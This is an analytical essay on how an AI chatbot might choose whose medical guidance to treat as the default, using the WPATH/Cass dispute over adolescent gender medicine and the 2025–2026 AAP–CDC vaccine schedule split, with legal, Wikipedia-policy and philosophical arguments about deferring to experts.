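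Critics consider the two decisions inconsistent. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) objects that Tennessee could act on its own judgment of the medical evidence while Colorado could not, despite broad agreement that conversion therapy harms minors. The Court's answer is that Tennessee regulated drugs and Colorado regulated speech, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly. That legal difference is real, but it is unrelated to which state had better evidence, so an AI can learn very little from these cases about how much a medical consensus is worth.

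### How does malpractice law use guidelines?

Malpractice cases are closer to the question an AI has to answer, because they are about whether a doctor treated a particular patient reasonably. In 2024, members of the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and law professors, approved a "restatement" of medical malpractice law. Courts often follow the institute's restatements but don't have to.

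Courts traditionally judged doctors mainly by what other doctors customarily did. Under the restatement, courts still consider what similar providers regard as competent care, but they rely less strictly on custom and have more room to consider research. A practice guideline counts as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. Either side can use a guideline, and the other can argue that it was badly made or didn't fit the patient.

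This is a good model for an authoritative default. A chatbot could start with the Endocrine Society's guideline and depart from it if the patient's circumstances or newer evidence gave it a specific reason to. It would also have had to consider whether the "guideline-directed" plan suited the 87-year-old woman with heart failure.

Patients can sometimes agree to care that departs from the prevailing standard. The *Chiles* majority cited the restatement on this point, according to The ALI Adviser, the institute's website. The majority also cited *Schneider v. Revici* (1987), in which a woman with breast cancer had turned down surgery for an unconventional treatment. The appeals court held that the jury should have considered whether she had knowingly accepted the risk. A chatbot can likewise discuss an option that a guideline doesn't recommend, as long as it clearly states the risks and that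 the option departs from the guideline.

The comparison between malpractice cases and chatbot advice has limits. In a malpractice case, the patient has already been injured and has to prove that the doctor's carelessness caused the injury. A chatbot gives its advice beforehand, usually without an examination or medical records, so it has less basis than a doctor for deciding that a patient is an exception.

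### How does Wikipedia rank medical sources?

Wikipedia's editors are mostly anonymous and need no medical training, so they aren't expected to judge treatments. Under its guideline on medical sources, editors should rely on reviews, textbooks, and guidelines or position statements from major expert bodies, and generally avoid citing individual studies. For whether a treatment works, the guideline ranks systematic reviews of randomized trials highest, systematic reviews that include other kinds of study lower, and expert opinion near the bottom.

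Under Wikipedia's guideline, editors should still report an association's advice when it doesn't match the research, but they should also cite the scientific literature and explain how the two differ. An AI following this rule would answer the parent's question by reporting that WPATH recommends hormones for some adolescents and that the York and McMaster teams found the evidence of benefit weak. This is the most useful rule an AI could borrow from Wikipedia, because it doesn't require the AI to decide whether WPATH is corrupt.

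When major bodies contradict each other, as the World Health Organization and the American Heart Association have done over salt, Wikipedia editors are supposed to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. This works badly for medical transition, because many of the associations that support it rely on WPATH and the Endocrine Society.

The conflict between WPATH and the Cass Review is hard to settle by ranking the sources, because "the Cass Review" covers two kinds of source. York's systematic reviews rank high as evidence about treatment, though below reviews of randomized trials. Cass's recommendations on how England should organize its clinics are expert advice, like much of SOC-8. Wikipedia's article on the review handles the conflict mainly by attributing Cass's findings to her and the objections to WPATH and other bodies, without stating who is right.

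Wikipedia editors have argued at length about how much space the critics deserve. The site classes gender-related disputes as a "contentious topic", which lets administrators restrict disruptive editors quickly, but administrators don't rule on which medical body is correct.

Wikipedia's guideline also tells editors not to reject a high-ranking source because they dislike its funding, methods or conclusions. This stops editors from removing York's reviews, or from removing McMaster's because SEGM commissioned them. But it also makes it hard to discount a guideline because of how it was written, no matter how damaging the emails are. An AI doesn't need such a strict rule, because it can compare a guideline with the underlying studies. Kaul and Khurshid go further and argue that medical AI should eventually help write guidelines instead of just citing them.

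### What doesn't carry over to a chatbot?

In court, each side has an opponent looking for mistakes in its evidence. In 2022 a federal judge in Alabama blocked the state's ban partly because WPATH recognized the drugs as established treatments. According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Comments on proposed rulemakings* (2026), the state then demanded WPATH's documents to test whether it deserved that deference, which brought out the emails about the minimum ages. A chatbot can't subpoena anyone and usually hears from one person, who may describe only one side, so it has to look for the best opposing evidence itself.

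A court's mistakes also affect a smaller area. The Fourth Circuit covers five states and the Fifth Circuit three, and their disagreement about WPATH showed others that the question was open. A widely used chatbot gives millions of people answers based on the same training and instructions. If it relies on the wrong body, there is no equivalent of a second court to disagree with it, and families in every state may get the same bad advice.

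Other people can see and correct what judges and Wikipedia editors decide. Judges publish their reasons and the losing side can appeal, while Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit. But the parent may be the only person who reads a chatbot's answer. The chatbot should therefore name the medical body it is relying on and say how strong the evidence is, so that the parent can take both to a doctor who may disagree.

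## Which rules of deference pass the test of the AAP and CDC vaccine split?

No simple rule about whom to trust gives good answers on both medical transition and childhood vaccines. "Follow the best systematic reviews" comes closest, but a review alone isn't enough to decide what a parent should do. An AI that followed the CDC would have changed its vaccine advice twice in ten weeks of 2026, for reasons that had little to do with how well the vaccines work.

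### How the split happened

For more than 60 years, the CDC's vaccine advice began with a vote by its advisory panel, ACIP. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026), written for US lawmakers, lists the ways this process broke down.

On May 27, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He had not consulted ACIP, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the ruling that later suspended most of the changes that followed. The CDC withdrew its recommendation for pregnant women but kept the vaccine on the children's schedule under "shared clinical decision-making", in which the family and doctor decide together. Under a routine recommendation, the default is to vaccinate.

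On June 9 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, and he named the first replacements two days later. The new committee voted in September to move COVID-19 vaccines to shared decision-making for adults and children. In December it did the same for the hepatitis B vaccine in babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

The AAP published its own schedule on August 19, 2025. Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" the same day, and warned doctors that the law would not shield them from liability for recommendations that differed from the CDC's list.

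The biggest change came on January 5, 2026, when the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without involving ACIP. A month earlier, President Trump had told the health department to compare the US schedule with those of other countries. The AAP's 2026 schedule kept routine protection against 18 diseases, according to Particle.news' *AAP Publishes Stand-Alone 2026 Child Vaccine Schedule, Defying CDC Overhaul*.

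These counts slightly overstate the cut. The CDC removed no vaccine from its schedule, and for RSV, a respiratory virus, it changed only the label on its advice. But it stopped advising every family to vaccinate against flu or rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea.

HHS argued in a fact sheet that the United States recommended more childhood doses in 2024 than any peer nation, and that trust in public health had fallen from 72% to 40% between 2020 and 2024. It also called for more large placebo-controlled trials. In its assessment, HHS kept nearly all the advice on "consensus" vaccines, which 20 other developed countries also recommend, and loosened the advice on the rest.

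The Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) points out that the assessment didn't explain how it chose the peer countries and contained little about how common the diseases are in the United States. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had similar amounts of rotavirus disease before vaccination and still adopted different policies, so a difference between two countries' schedules doesn't show which one is mistaken. The worry about trust is more serious, because a schedule that parents reject protects fewer children. But it is a reason to explain the advice better or enforce it less strictly, not evidence about any particular vaccine.

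### Why did a judge suspend the changes?

The AAP and several other groups had sued in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy in Boston suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and all the new committee's votes.

Several federal laws tie free vaccines and insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations, so Murphy held that the CDC couldn't rewrite the schedule without the panel. The CDC also hadn't explained why it was abandoning a practice it had followed for decades. The law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", but only six of the panel's 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members used to take about two years, while Kennedy's first appointments took less than four months, even on the most generous reading.

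Murphy left the May 2025 COVID-19 order in place because it was unclear whether he could review it. The plaintiffs' announcement, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), wrongly says that the ruling "overturns" that order. A chatbot relying on the announcement could have told parents that the CDC again recommended the vaccine for all healthy children.

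The ruling is preliminary and mostly concerns procedure. Murphy found the plaintiffs' evidence of a risk to public health more convincing than the evidence against it, but he wrote that he was not dictating what officials may say about vaccines. The faults he found, like most of the WPATH emails, are undercutting defeaters. One of the suspended votes recommended clesrovimab, a new antibody that protects babies from RSV. The committee's makeup is a reason not to rely on that vote, but it isn't evidence that the antibody doesn't work.

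The government appealed in April, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on October 6. *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, by tdefender in a newsletter of Children's Health Defense, the vaccine-critical group that Kennedy used to chair, reports that a health department lawyer said Kennedy wanted to "get the ACIP back to work". Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that parts of the order puzzled the judges, and one couldn't tell what authority it was based on. So Murphy's ruling on the appointments may be overturned. But the government is not contesting the suspension of the January schedule, according to Jaxen in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter sympathetic to Kennedy. If that is right, winning the appeal wouldn't by itself restore the shorter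 schedule.

### Which schedule is in force now?

The CDC has restored the immunization schedules dated July 2, 2025, according to MHA's *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order*. These are mostly the January 2025 schedules, with a few additions from April and the May change on COVID-19. Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) calls them the June 2024 schedule, which doesn't match what the CDC did. The rotavirus, flu and hepatitis B vaccines are routine again, including the hepatitis B dose at birth.

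The CDC's *2026-2027 COVID-19 Vaccination Guidance for People Who Are Not Immunocompromised* (2026), dated September 23, recommends the new vaccine for all adults and for children 6 months and older whose immune systems are moderately or severely weakened. It leaves the decision for other children to parents and doctors, and says the balance of benefit and risk is least favorable for those who aren't at increased risk. According to NCPA's *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccines for this respiratory season* (2026), a notice from a pharmacists' association, the agency, citing legal uncertainty, says its July 2025 recommendations remain in effect this season.

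Scripps News' *CDC delay leaves some children waiting for updated COVID-19 vaccines* reports that the AAP recommends the vaccine for every child aged 6 to 23 months who can safely have it and for older children at high risk, and wants doctors to offer it to any other child whose parents want it. For children, the split has narrowed mostly to whether a healthy toddler should get a COVID-19 vaccine by default. The only one approved at that age is approved only for children with at least one risk factor, so the AAP is recommending off-label use for healthy toddlers. Every drug used for medical transition in minors is also used off-label. Off-label status doesn't show how good the evidence is in either case.

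This could change soon. In May 2026 Trump signed an order calling the assessment behind the January schedule a "guiding resource" and directing the CDC and ACIP to review it. The CDC asked for ACIP nominations on October 30, but the committee still had no working membership in early December. Jaxen reports that its next meeting is due in late February 2027. A chatbot that answers from training data alone could easily give a parent a schedule that stopped being in force months ago.

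### How did others choose a new default?

By March 2026, 30 states had stopped using CDC recommendations as their benchmark for some or all childhood vaccines, according to *The Court’s Opening Shot on Federal Vaccine Policy Changes*, from the health policy research organization KFF. Five of them had Republican governors. The states relied instead on experts outside the federal government, an older CDC schedule or their own health officials. Particle.news counted at least 28 state health departments that planned to follow the AAP.

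Insurers mostly kept following the old ACIP's recommendations. Their trade group says its members will cover every vaccine ACIP recommends, at no cost to patients, through the end of 2027, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't help with new products. Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine won approval in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, but ACIP couldn't vote on it, so private insurers don't have to cover it.

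The Congressional Research Service says that the health department can still issue new recommendations without violating the order. Critics of the ruling therefore exaggerate this problem when they claim that nobody can now update federal advice, as tdefender does in *How a Gaggle of Vaccine Trade Groups Got a Federal Judge*. But a default that can't respond to new products gets less useful every year, even if all its old advice is sound.

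The American Medical Association and the Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, reviewed research on flu, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines and published the results in *JAMA* in September, according to KSL's *Respiratory virus season has arrived. Flu, COVID-19 and RSV vaccines are available*. The AAP and the associations of family doctors, obstetricians and infectious disease specialists then used these reviews in their recommendations. Because the four associations drew on the same reviews, their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate reviews would be, but they looked at the evidence before giving advice. In 2023, by contrast, the AAP reaffirmed its statement on medical transition before reviewing the evidence.

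### Six rules and two parents

Suppose the parent of a two-month-old asks a chatbot whether the baby should get the rotavirus vaccine, and the parent of the 14-year-old asks about hormones. A rule passes if the answers it produces match the strength of the evidence and change only when the evidence does.

| Rule | Rotavirus vaccine at two months | Hormones at 14 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the government agency | Yes, then "decide with your doctor" from January to March 2026, then yes | No | Fails on both |
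| Follow the specialist association | Yes | Usually not yet, or no set age, depending on the association | Passes on vaccines only |
| Follow the majority of bodies | Yes among US associations, but no consensus among peer countries | Supportive among US associations, more cautious in several European countries | Fails on both |
| Follow the body with the sounder process | Yes | Only in exceptional cases, if that body is Sweden's | Passes on vaccines; incomplete on hormones |
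| Follow the best systematic reviews | Strong evidence of benefit | Weak evidence of short-term benefit, and none comparing 14 with 16 | Accurate on both, but gives no advice |
| Follow the user's local authority | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Right about law and access only |

The agency's answers depend too much on who runs it. A senior health official wanted WPATH's minimum ages removed in 2022, and three years later the same department called the treatments harmful, though the research had changed far less than the department's position. Models that favor government sources may be moving toward this rule though no one chose it.

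Robert Malone, one of the suspended ACIP members, defends the rule on democratic grounds. Malone News' *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* argues that voters gave Kennedy a mandate for reform and that judges shouldn't block it. That is a reasonable argument about who should set public policy, but an election can't settle whether a vaccine prevents diarrhea. When Murphy asked in one hearing whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said no. A chatbot that always followed the agency would have no protection against such a policy either.

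Even a chatbot that defers to the CDC may struggle to find out what it recommends. In the fall of 2026, some CDC material advised all adults to get a COVID-19 vaccine, while other material left the decision to doctors and their patients aged 64 or younger, according to TechTarget's *Medical groups continue to diverge from CDC on fall vaccine schedule*.

The specialist rule works for the baby because pediatricians' advice on rotavirus has good evidence behind it. For the 14-year-old, the rule leaves open which specialists to ask, and the Endocrine Society, WPATH and the AAP differ on age. A chatbot following the rule also has no reason to mention that the evidence is weak unless the association it follows does.

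If an AI defers to the majority, the result depends on which bodies it counts. Particle.news reports that 12 medical organizations endorsed the AAP's vaccine schedule, and most American associations also support access to medical transition. Among national health authorities, however, the rotavirus vaccine loses its "consensus" status, and several European countries restrict medical transition for minors. The health department's vaccine assessment applied a version of this rule by counting countries. Both counts treat bodies that copied each other as independent.

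Deferring to the body with the best process works better. The advice to vaccinate against rotavirus went through the old ACIP, which had a standard framework for moving from evidence to a recommendation and explaining the other factors it considered. The January change skipped ACIP and came from three officials with no role at the CDC. On hormones, the York reviewers recommended only the Swedish and Finnish guidelines for use, so this rule favors caution. But Australia read similar evidence on puberty blockers and left the choice to families, so an AI that follows the rule can end up presenting one body's values as a finding. The rule also favors bodies whose private emails haven't become public, since flaws in their process are harder to see. And a poor process sometimes produces good advice, as when the replacement ACIP reaffirmed yearly flu vaccination for everyone 6 months and older.

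Systematic reviews and the trials behind them separate the two cases most clearly. Researchers tested each of the two rotavirus vaccines now used in the United States against a placebo in more than 60,000 infants and found far fewer severe cases in the vaccinated groups. The vaccines carry a small risk of bowel blockage. No randomized trial has tested hormones in adolescents with gender dysphoria. The health department is right that researchers have studied the whole vaccine schedule much less than individual vaccines, but that doesn't cast doubt on the rotavirus vaccines.

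This rule falls short because the parent asked what to do, and a review doesn't establish when to give doses or how much a small risk should count against a small benefit. Two careful panels could read the same review and disagree about whether a healthy toddler should get a COVID-19 vaccine. A chatbot therefore also needs a guideline, preferably from a panel that used the reviews and explained its values.

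The local rule is right for questions about which vaccines a family can legally get, who will pay and whether a pharmacist can give them. About half of American children qualify for a federal program that supplies free vaccines, and federal law ties its list to ACIP, so their parents still depend on federal decisions even in a state that follows the AAP. But a baby's risk from rotavirus doesn't change at a state border. Countries can have better reasons to differ, such as how common a disease is or how easily families can reach a hospital. Even so, the four Nordic countries' rotavirus policies show that a country's advice doesn't always reflect how much disease it has.

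### Is it inconsistent to trust the AAP on only one of these topics?

Two documents from the same organization can differ in their evidence and in the process that produced them, so it can be reasonable to trust one and doubt the other. Someone who accepts the AAP's vaccine schedule but doubts its statement on medical transition, or does the opposite, is not necessarily choosing experts to suit their politics, though it can look that way.

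The AAP's 2026 vaccine schedule and its transition statement are both policy statements, as NEJM Clinician shows for the schedule, so the label doesn't distinguish them, but their evidence does. Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule* reports that the 2026 schedule is largely unchanged from the AAP's August 2025 version, and most of its advice dates from when the AAP and ACIP worked together. It therefore draws on decades of ACIP reviews, many of them of randomized trials. The transition statement had no systematic review, and its critics dispute several of its citations. A reader can apply the same test to both and trust the schedule much more.

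The reverse position, trusting the AAP on hormones but not on rotavirus, is harder to defend on medical grounds because the hormone advice has neither better evidence nor a better process behind it. Someone could still hold a consistent view about who should decide, such as that families should make both choices with a doctor. That view doesn't require believing that the two treatments have equally good evidence.

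The government's positions should also be judged separately. A reader can accept the health department's finding that the evidence on treating minors with gender dysphoria is weak, because reviews from York and McMaster found much the same, and still reject its January vaccine schedule. Someone who accepts both because they come from the government, or rejects both because Kennedy runs the department, hasn't checked the evidence for either.

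Saying "it differs by topic" can become an excuse for believing whatever one likes, so a critic must be able to check the differences. The COVID-19 advice for toddlers is a good test of whether an AI trusts the AAP's vaccine advice because of the evidence. If it does, it would be less firm about vaccinating a healthy one-year-old against COVID-19 than against rotavirus, and would mention that the CDC leaves the COVID-19 decision to the family.

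### Is the AAP a trade association?

Kennedy's allies argue that the AAP shouldn't be a default authority on anything because it represents an industry. tdefender calls it a "trade group" and reports that it receives funding from the vaccine makers Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi. The general counsel of Children's Health Defense calls it "deeply conflicted" on the subject. In January 2026 the group sued the AAP, accusing it of a racketeering scheme to mislead the public about vaccine safety. The case was still pending in October.

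The AAP's own lawsuit shows another side of the conflict of interest. To get the January schedule suspended, the plaintiffs had to show that it harmed them, and one harm they described was the unpaid time doctors would spend discussing vaccines that used to be routine. Murphy accepted this argument. So pediatricians have a financial reason to prefer routine recommendations to shared decisions, apart from what is best for children.

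But the charge doesn't explain why the AAP would be wrong about rotavirus in particular. The old ACIP and several other countries gave the same advice. The critics reply that the old ACIP was compromised too. Mark Gorton, president of the Kennedy-aligned MAHA Institute, called its members "incredibly corrupt and incredibly conflicted" in AP's *A judge’s ruling halts momentum on RFK Jr.’s vaccine agenda* (2026), though he names no member or payment in the quotation. The trials are the best answer to this dispute because anyone can read the results without trusting the AAP. Manufacturers paid for many of them, which is a reason to check them carefully.

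The charge also can't justify trusting the AAP on one topic and not the other, because its members work as pediatricians in both. An AI could reasonably trust the AAP a little less on every topic and rely more on the evidence behind each document. This would barely change its answer about rotavirus, but it would change its answer about hormones more, because the AAP's statement on hormones has so little else to support it.

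### How could someone test a chatbot for consistency?

The BMJ Open audit of five chatbots took place in February 2025, before the split, so it can't show which side they would take now. A fair test has to hold the evidence constant and change the organizations' names. Comparing how often a chatbot agrees with the AAP on vaccines and on hormones wouldn't work, since a good chatbot should be firmer about rotavirus vaccination than about hormones.

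A researcher could invent two treatments, a vaccine and a drug for gender dysphoria, and write a short summary of all the evidence on each. In half the versions, the AAP recommends the treatment and the CDC advises against it, and in the other half they swap. The evidence is either strong or weak, and the body in favor either did or didn't commission a systematic review before recommending the treatment. These four choices make 16 versions. Presenting the sources in both orders, as Schuster and colleagues did, doubles that to 32.

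The researcher would then calculate two numbers for each topic:

name effect = P(chatbot recommends it when the AAP is in favor) − P(chatbot recommends it when the CDC is in favor)

evidence effect = P(chatbot recommends it when the evidence is strong) − P(chatbot recommends it when the evidence is weak)

Suppose a chatbot recommends the invented vaccine 70% of the time when the AAP favors it and 40% when the CDC does, a name effect of 30 percentage points. For the invented drug, the figures are 45% and 55%, a name effect of −10 points. The evidence is the same, so the 40-point gap between the two name effects suggests that the chatbot has learned which side to take on each topic. A consistent chatbot would have similar, preferably small, name effects on both topics and a large evidence effect on both.

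Some of the gap could still be reasonable, because the AAP's record is better on vaccines than on medical transition, and a model may be responding to that. The versions that describe the AAP's process help test this explanation. If the chatbot is told that the AAP commissioned a proper review of the drug and still defers to the AAP less than it would on a vaccine, the record is a weaker justification for the gap.

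Invented treatments may not reveal habits a model has learned from real arguments, so the researcher should also ask the two parents' actual questions. Graders would check whether the answer names the body it relies on, gives the right date for the schedule, describes the strength of the evidence accurately and keeps the law separate from the medicine. They could repeat each question with the parent mentioning that they vote Republican or Democratic, which should not change the model's account of the evidence.

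## When should an AI stop treating a body's guidance as the default?

An AI should stop giving a body's guidance as the answer when documents show that the body did not follow its own method on the point in question. It should stop relying on a body's account of the evidence when independent reviews contradict that account. In both cases it can still report what the body recommends. Disagreement among associations is only a reason to examine the evidence more closely.

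Much of the theory behind these rules comes from philosophers who asked when a layperson should trust an expert. A chatbot is in both positions, because it defers to medical associations and parents defer to it.

### Should an authority's judgment replace one's own?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's view should replace a person's own judgment if the authority is more reliable than they are. If they only give the authority's view extra weight, they will be wrong as often as the authority in the cases where this leads them to agree with it, but as often as before in the cases where they still disagree. They can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

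Lackey (2018) explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* how Linda Zagzebski extended this argument from politics to belief in general. In Zagzebski's view, a person keeps their other reasons but no longer weighs them against the authority's word. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next color. People guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right in about 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats pick green every time and are right in 75% of cases.

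Lackey objects that Zagzebski's view leaves no way to notice a bad authority. Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour has reason to stop treating the doctor as an authority. But the patient can see that the prescription is absurd only by comparing it with what else they know about pills, which is the weighing Zagzebski rules out. A chatbot that treated WPATH's word as final would have the same problem, since it would give no weight to the York or McMaster reviews.

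Hexsel, another philosopher, defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's view, in which people may disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. He argues that this version doesn't leave people vulnerable to predatory experts, a danger Lackey raised in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*.

Lackey argues that people would do better than the rats by following an authority except when its advice is highly doubtful. That depends on how well they choose the exceptions. Suppose an association is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a chatbot overrules it on ten. If the association was wrong on six of those, the chatbot loses four correct answers and gains six, so it gets 92 right. If the association was wrong on only three, the chatbot loses seven and gains three, so it gets 86 right. A chatbot should therefore reverse an association's advice only when the association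 is probably wrong. It needs less reason to call a question uncertain, because that doesn't assert the opposite of the advice.

Lackey would treat experts as advisers, much as jurors weigh the testimony of expert witnesses. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose reliable colleague has told her, without giving reasons, that a patient has pancreatic cancer. Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis but shouldn't flatly assert it, because she can't answer the patient's questions. A chatbot that has learned only that "WPATH recommends hormones" is no better placed to tell a parent that they work.

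### How can a layperson choose between experts?

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

A layperson who can't judge an argument can still notice which side answers objections. By this test, it counts against the AAP that it doesn't seem to have published the evidence review it ordered in 2023.

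Agreement is worth less than it looks. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds support for a claim only if:

P(second expert agrees | first believes the claim and it is true) > P(second expert agrees | first believes the claim and it is false)

Goldman argues that if a guru's followers would agree with the guru whether or not the guru was right, their agreement adds no evidence. The American Medical Association said that standards of care were outside its expertise, so it would probably have supported access to treatment whether or not WPATH was right about 14-year-olds. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a chatbot has to find out how each association reached its position before it can judge how much their agreement counts as evidence.

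To support checking experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study that found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The same check gives reasons for caution about both sides of the hormone dispute, since WPATH's members often provide the treatments and SEGM, which commissioned McMaster's reviews, opposes WPATH's approach.

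Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. People who can't predict an eclipse can still check an expert's prediction by being in the right place on the day. Similarly, trials checked the advice on hormone therapy after menopause. Track records help least where long-term results are scarce, as they are for adolescents who take hormones.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople can't reliably reach a better justified judgment when experts conflict. That may be too pessimistic for an AI. Goldman assumed a novice without the time or ability to become an expert, but an AI can read the studies and partly judge the claim for itself.

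### Three positions

One position is that an AI should keep deferring until the body or its peers revise the guidance. Supporters can argue that associations, unlike chatbots, include people who have treated the condition and who answer for their mistakes. A chatbot's assessment that a panel is wrong may well be less reliable than the panel's judgment. Doctors and patients would also know what to expect from a chatbot that followed this rule.

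Another option is for the AI to rely directly on the evidence reviews. A review has a published method, so readers don't have to trust the panel that later used it. The AI's confidence also then rises or falls as the research changes.

The last option is for the AI to report the dispute without choosing a default. It then respects the parent's right to decide and doesn't claim to know which experts are right. This is also similar to how Lackey wants an adviser to act, by giving reasons instead of asking for trust.

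All three approaches produce errors, but of different kinds. An AI that keeps deferring repeats an association's mistake until someone corrects it. Kaul and Khurshid describe a medical AI answer that followed guidelines from 2018, ignored more precise lab measurements, and gave no hint that newer guidelines might use different reasoning. An AI that goes to the reviews adds its own mistakes in reading them, and still has to turn a rating into advice. An AI that only reports disputes may say nothing false but leave the parent of a two-month-old without a usable answer.

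The main danger for an AI with no default is false balance. In early 2026, it could have presented rotavirus vaccination as an open question because the CDC had changed a label. Continued deference avoids this but can hide real disagreement, such as the dispute over hormone treatment. Evidence reviews distinguish the two cases better. But much ordinary medicine lacks strong trials, so an AI that quoted only the reviews' ratings could make a lot of sensible treatment sound dubious.

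People can manipulate an AI whether it defers by default to associations, to reviews or to no one. They can pressure an association or replace an advisory panel's members, as Kennedy did with ACIP. They can also commission a review. Utah's legislators ordered one and Trump ordered another, and the two reached opposite conclusions about treating minors. An AI with no default is probably the easiest to manipulate, because all it takes is an objector with an official-sounding name.

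Each of these problems is worse because a chatbot answers so many people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal an unreliable human expert. If a chatbot also decided how to weigh fertility against relief from distress, it would impose that choice on every family that asked.

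Lange proposes that people who rely on an AI should defer to it by default, but withhold or revisit that deference when the question lies outside its field, evidence shows bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they know something its answer probably didn't account for. The rule works just as well for an AI that relies on a medical association. It keeps the advantages of deferring while leaving the source open to question, but it is hard to decide what counts as one of these exceptions.

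### Which triggers are enough?

**A documented departure from the body's own method** is enough on its own for an AI to stop treating a claim as the default, if the departure affected that claim. WPATH deleted its minimum ages after a vote had approved them, without holding another vote or citing new evidence. An AI therefore can't present the lack of a minimum age as WPATH's considered view that age doesn't matter. Before relying on a departure, the AI should check the documents and the body's reply, and it should ignore departures that couldn't have changed the text.

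Some departures from the default apply to a whole document. According to a critical letter, *The SAHCS gender-affirming healthcare guideline* (Patrick, 2026), a South African journal disclosed in March 2026 that a guideline on medical transition it had published in 2021 hadn't gone through its standard external peer review. Peer review is therefore no longer a reason to trust that guideline, but the disclosure doesn't show which of its recommendations are wrong.

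Failing an outside standard is different from breaking one's own rules. Wright (2026), in *WPATH's 'Standards of Care' Don't Meet Basic Standards*, reports that a team led by Yuan Zhang judged key SOC-8 chapters to fall short as evidence-based guidelines, which supports what York found. But *Rebuttal to: 'Gender affirming healthcare' is not what the family physician needs to know*, which defends the South African guideline, points out that none of the 23 guidelines York assessed scored above 70% in all six areas. If a low score in any area were enough reason to stop treating a guideline as the default, an AI would have to drop all 23, including Sweden's.

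An AI should stop relying on a body's account of the evidence when **independent reviews contradict it**, as they do SOC-8's implied claim of high-quality evidence for treating adolescents. But the contradiction doesn't by itself overturn the recommendation, because a panel can reasonably suggest a treatment on weak evidence, as Australia's did.

The AI also has to read the reviews, because people on both sides misdescribe them. A critic of the South African guideline wrote that the Johns Hopkins review of hormones showed "no evidence for efficacy and safety". The guideline's defenders correctly replied that the review had linked hormones to less depression and anxiety and a better quality of life, but they left out the reviewers' low rating of the strength of that finding.

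**A split among peer bodies** isn't enough by itself to stop treating one body's guidance as the default, but direct contradictions are rare enough to deserve attention. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) used a logic program to compare guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes and for heart and kidney disease. It found 37 pairs of recommendations that contradicted each other outright and 2,442 that conflict only in particular circumstances, such as when a patient has both kidney disease and low blood pressure.

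The AI then has to ask whether the dissenting body is a peer. The Manhattan Institute's *HHS Issues New Demands to Major Medical Associations and More* names two American groups that have broken with the associations' consensus on medical transition for minors: the American Society of Plastic Surgeons and the American College of Pediatricians. The plastic surgeons have expertise in surgery but much less in hormones. The American College of Pediatricians is a small, socially conservative group whose name is easy to confuse with the AAP's. An AI should mention a dissent when the dissenters know the subject and give reasons, rather than just counting how many groups dissent.

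When a body **withdraws its own advice**, an AI should stop treating that advice as the default. Whether the new advice deserves more trust depends on why the body changed its position. According to Metro Weekly's *Plastic Surgeons Walk Back Support for Trans Youth Surgery* (2026), the American Society of Plastic Surgeons opposed restrictions on treating minors in 2019, acknowledged "considerable uncertainty" about surgery in 2024, and in 2026 advised delaying surgery until age 19.

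Metro Weekly links the last step to a New York jury's award of $2 million to a woman who had her breasts removed at 16 and later regretted it. But the society had begun to change its position well before the verdict, and Scot Glasberg, a former president of the society, attributed the change to evidence reviews. Both explanations may be partly right, so an AI should report the new position and rely on the reviews for the evidence.

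An AI should wait for WPATH to revise its standards before telling anyone that the recommendations have changed. Lawyers' statements in court shouldn't count as a retreat. On the same day in July 2026, WPATH defended its statements as "opinions" in one motion and called SOC-8 "a professional consensus" in another.

### One claim or the whole body?

An AI should normally stop deferring to a body on one claim at a time. Lackey's account of rejecting an authority shows why losing all trust in it at once is dangerous. A person who has relied on the authority alone has ignored all the other evidence, and so has nothing else to rely on. A chatbot that stopped trusting the AAP entirely because of its statement on medical transition would lose a good source on vaccines.

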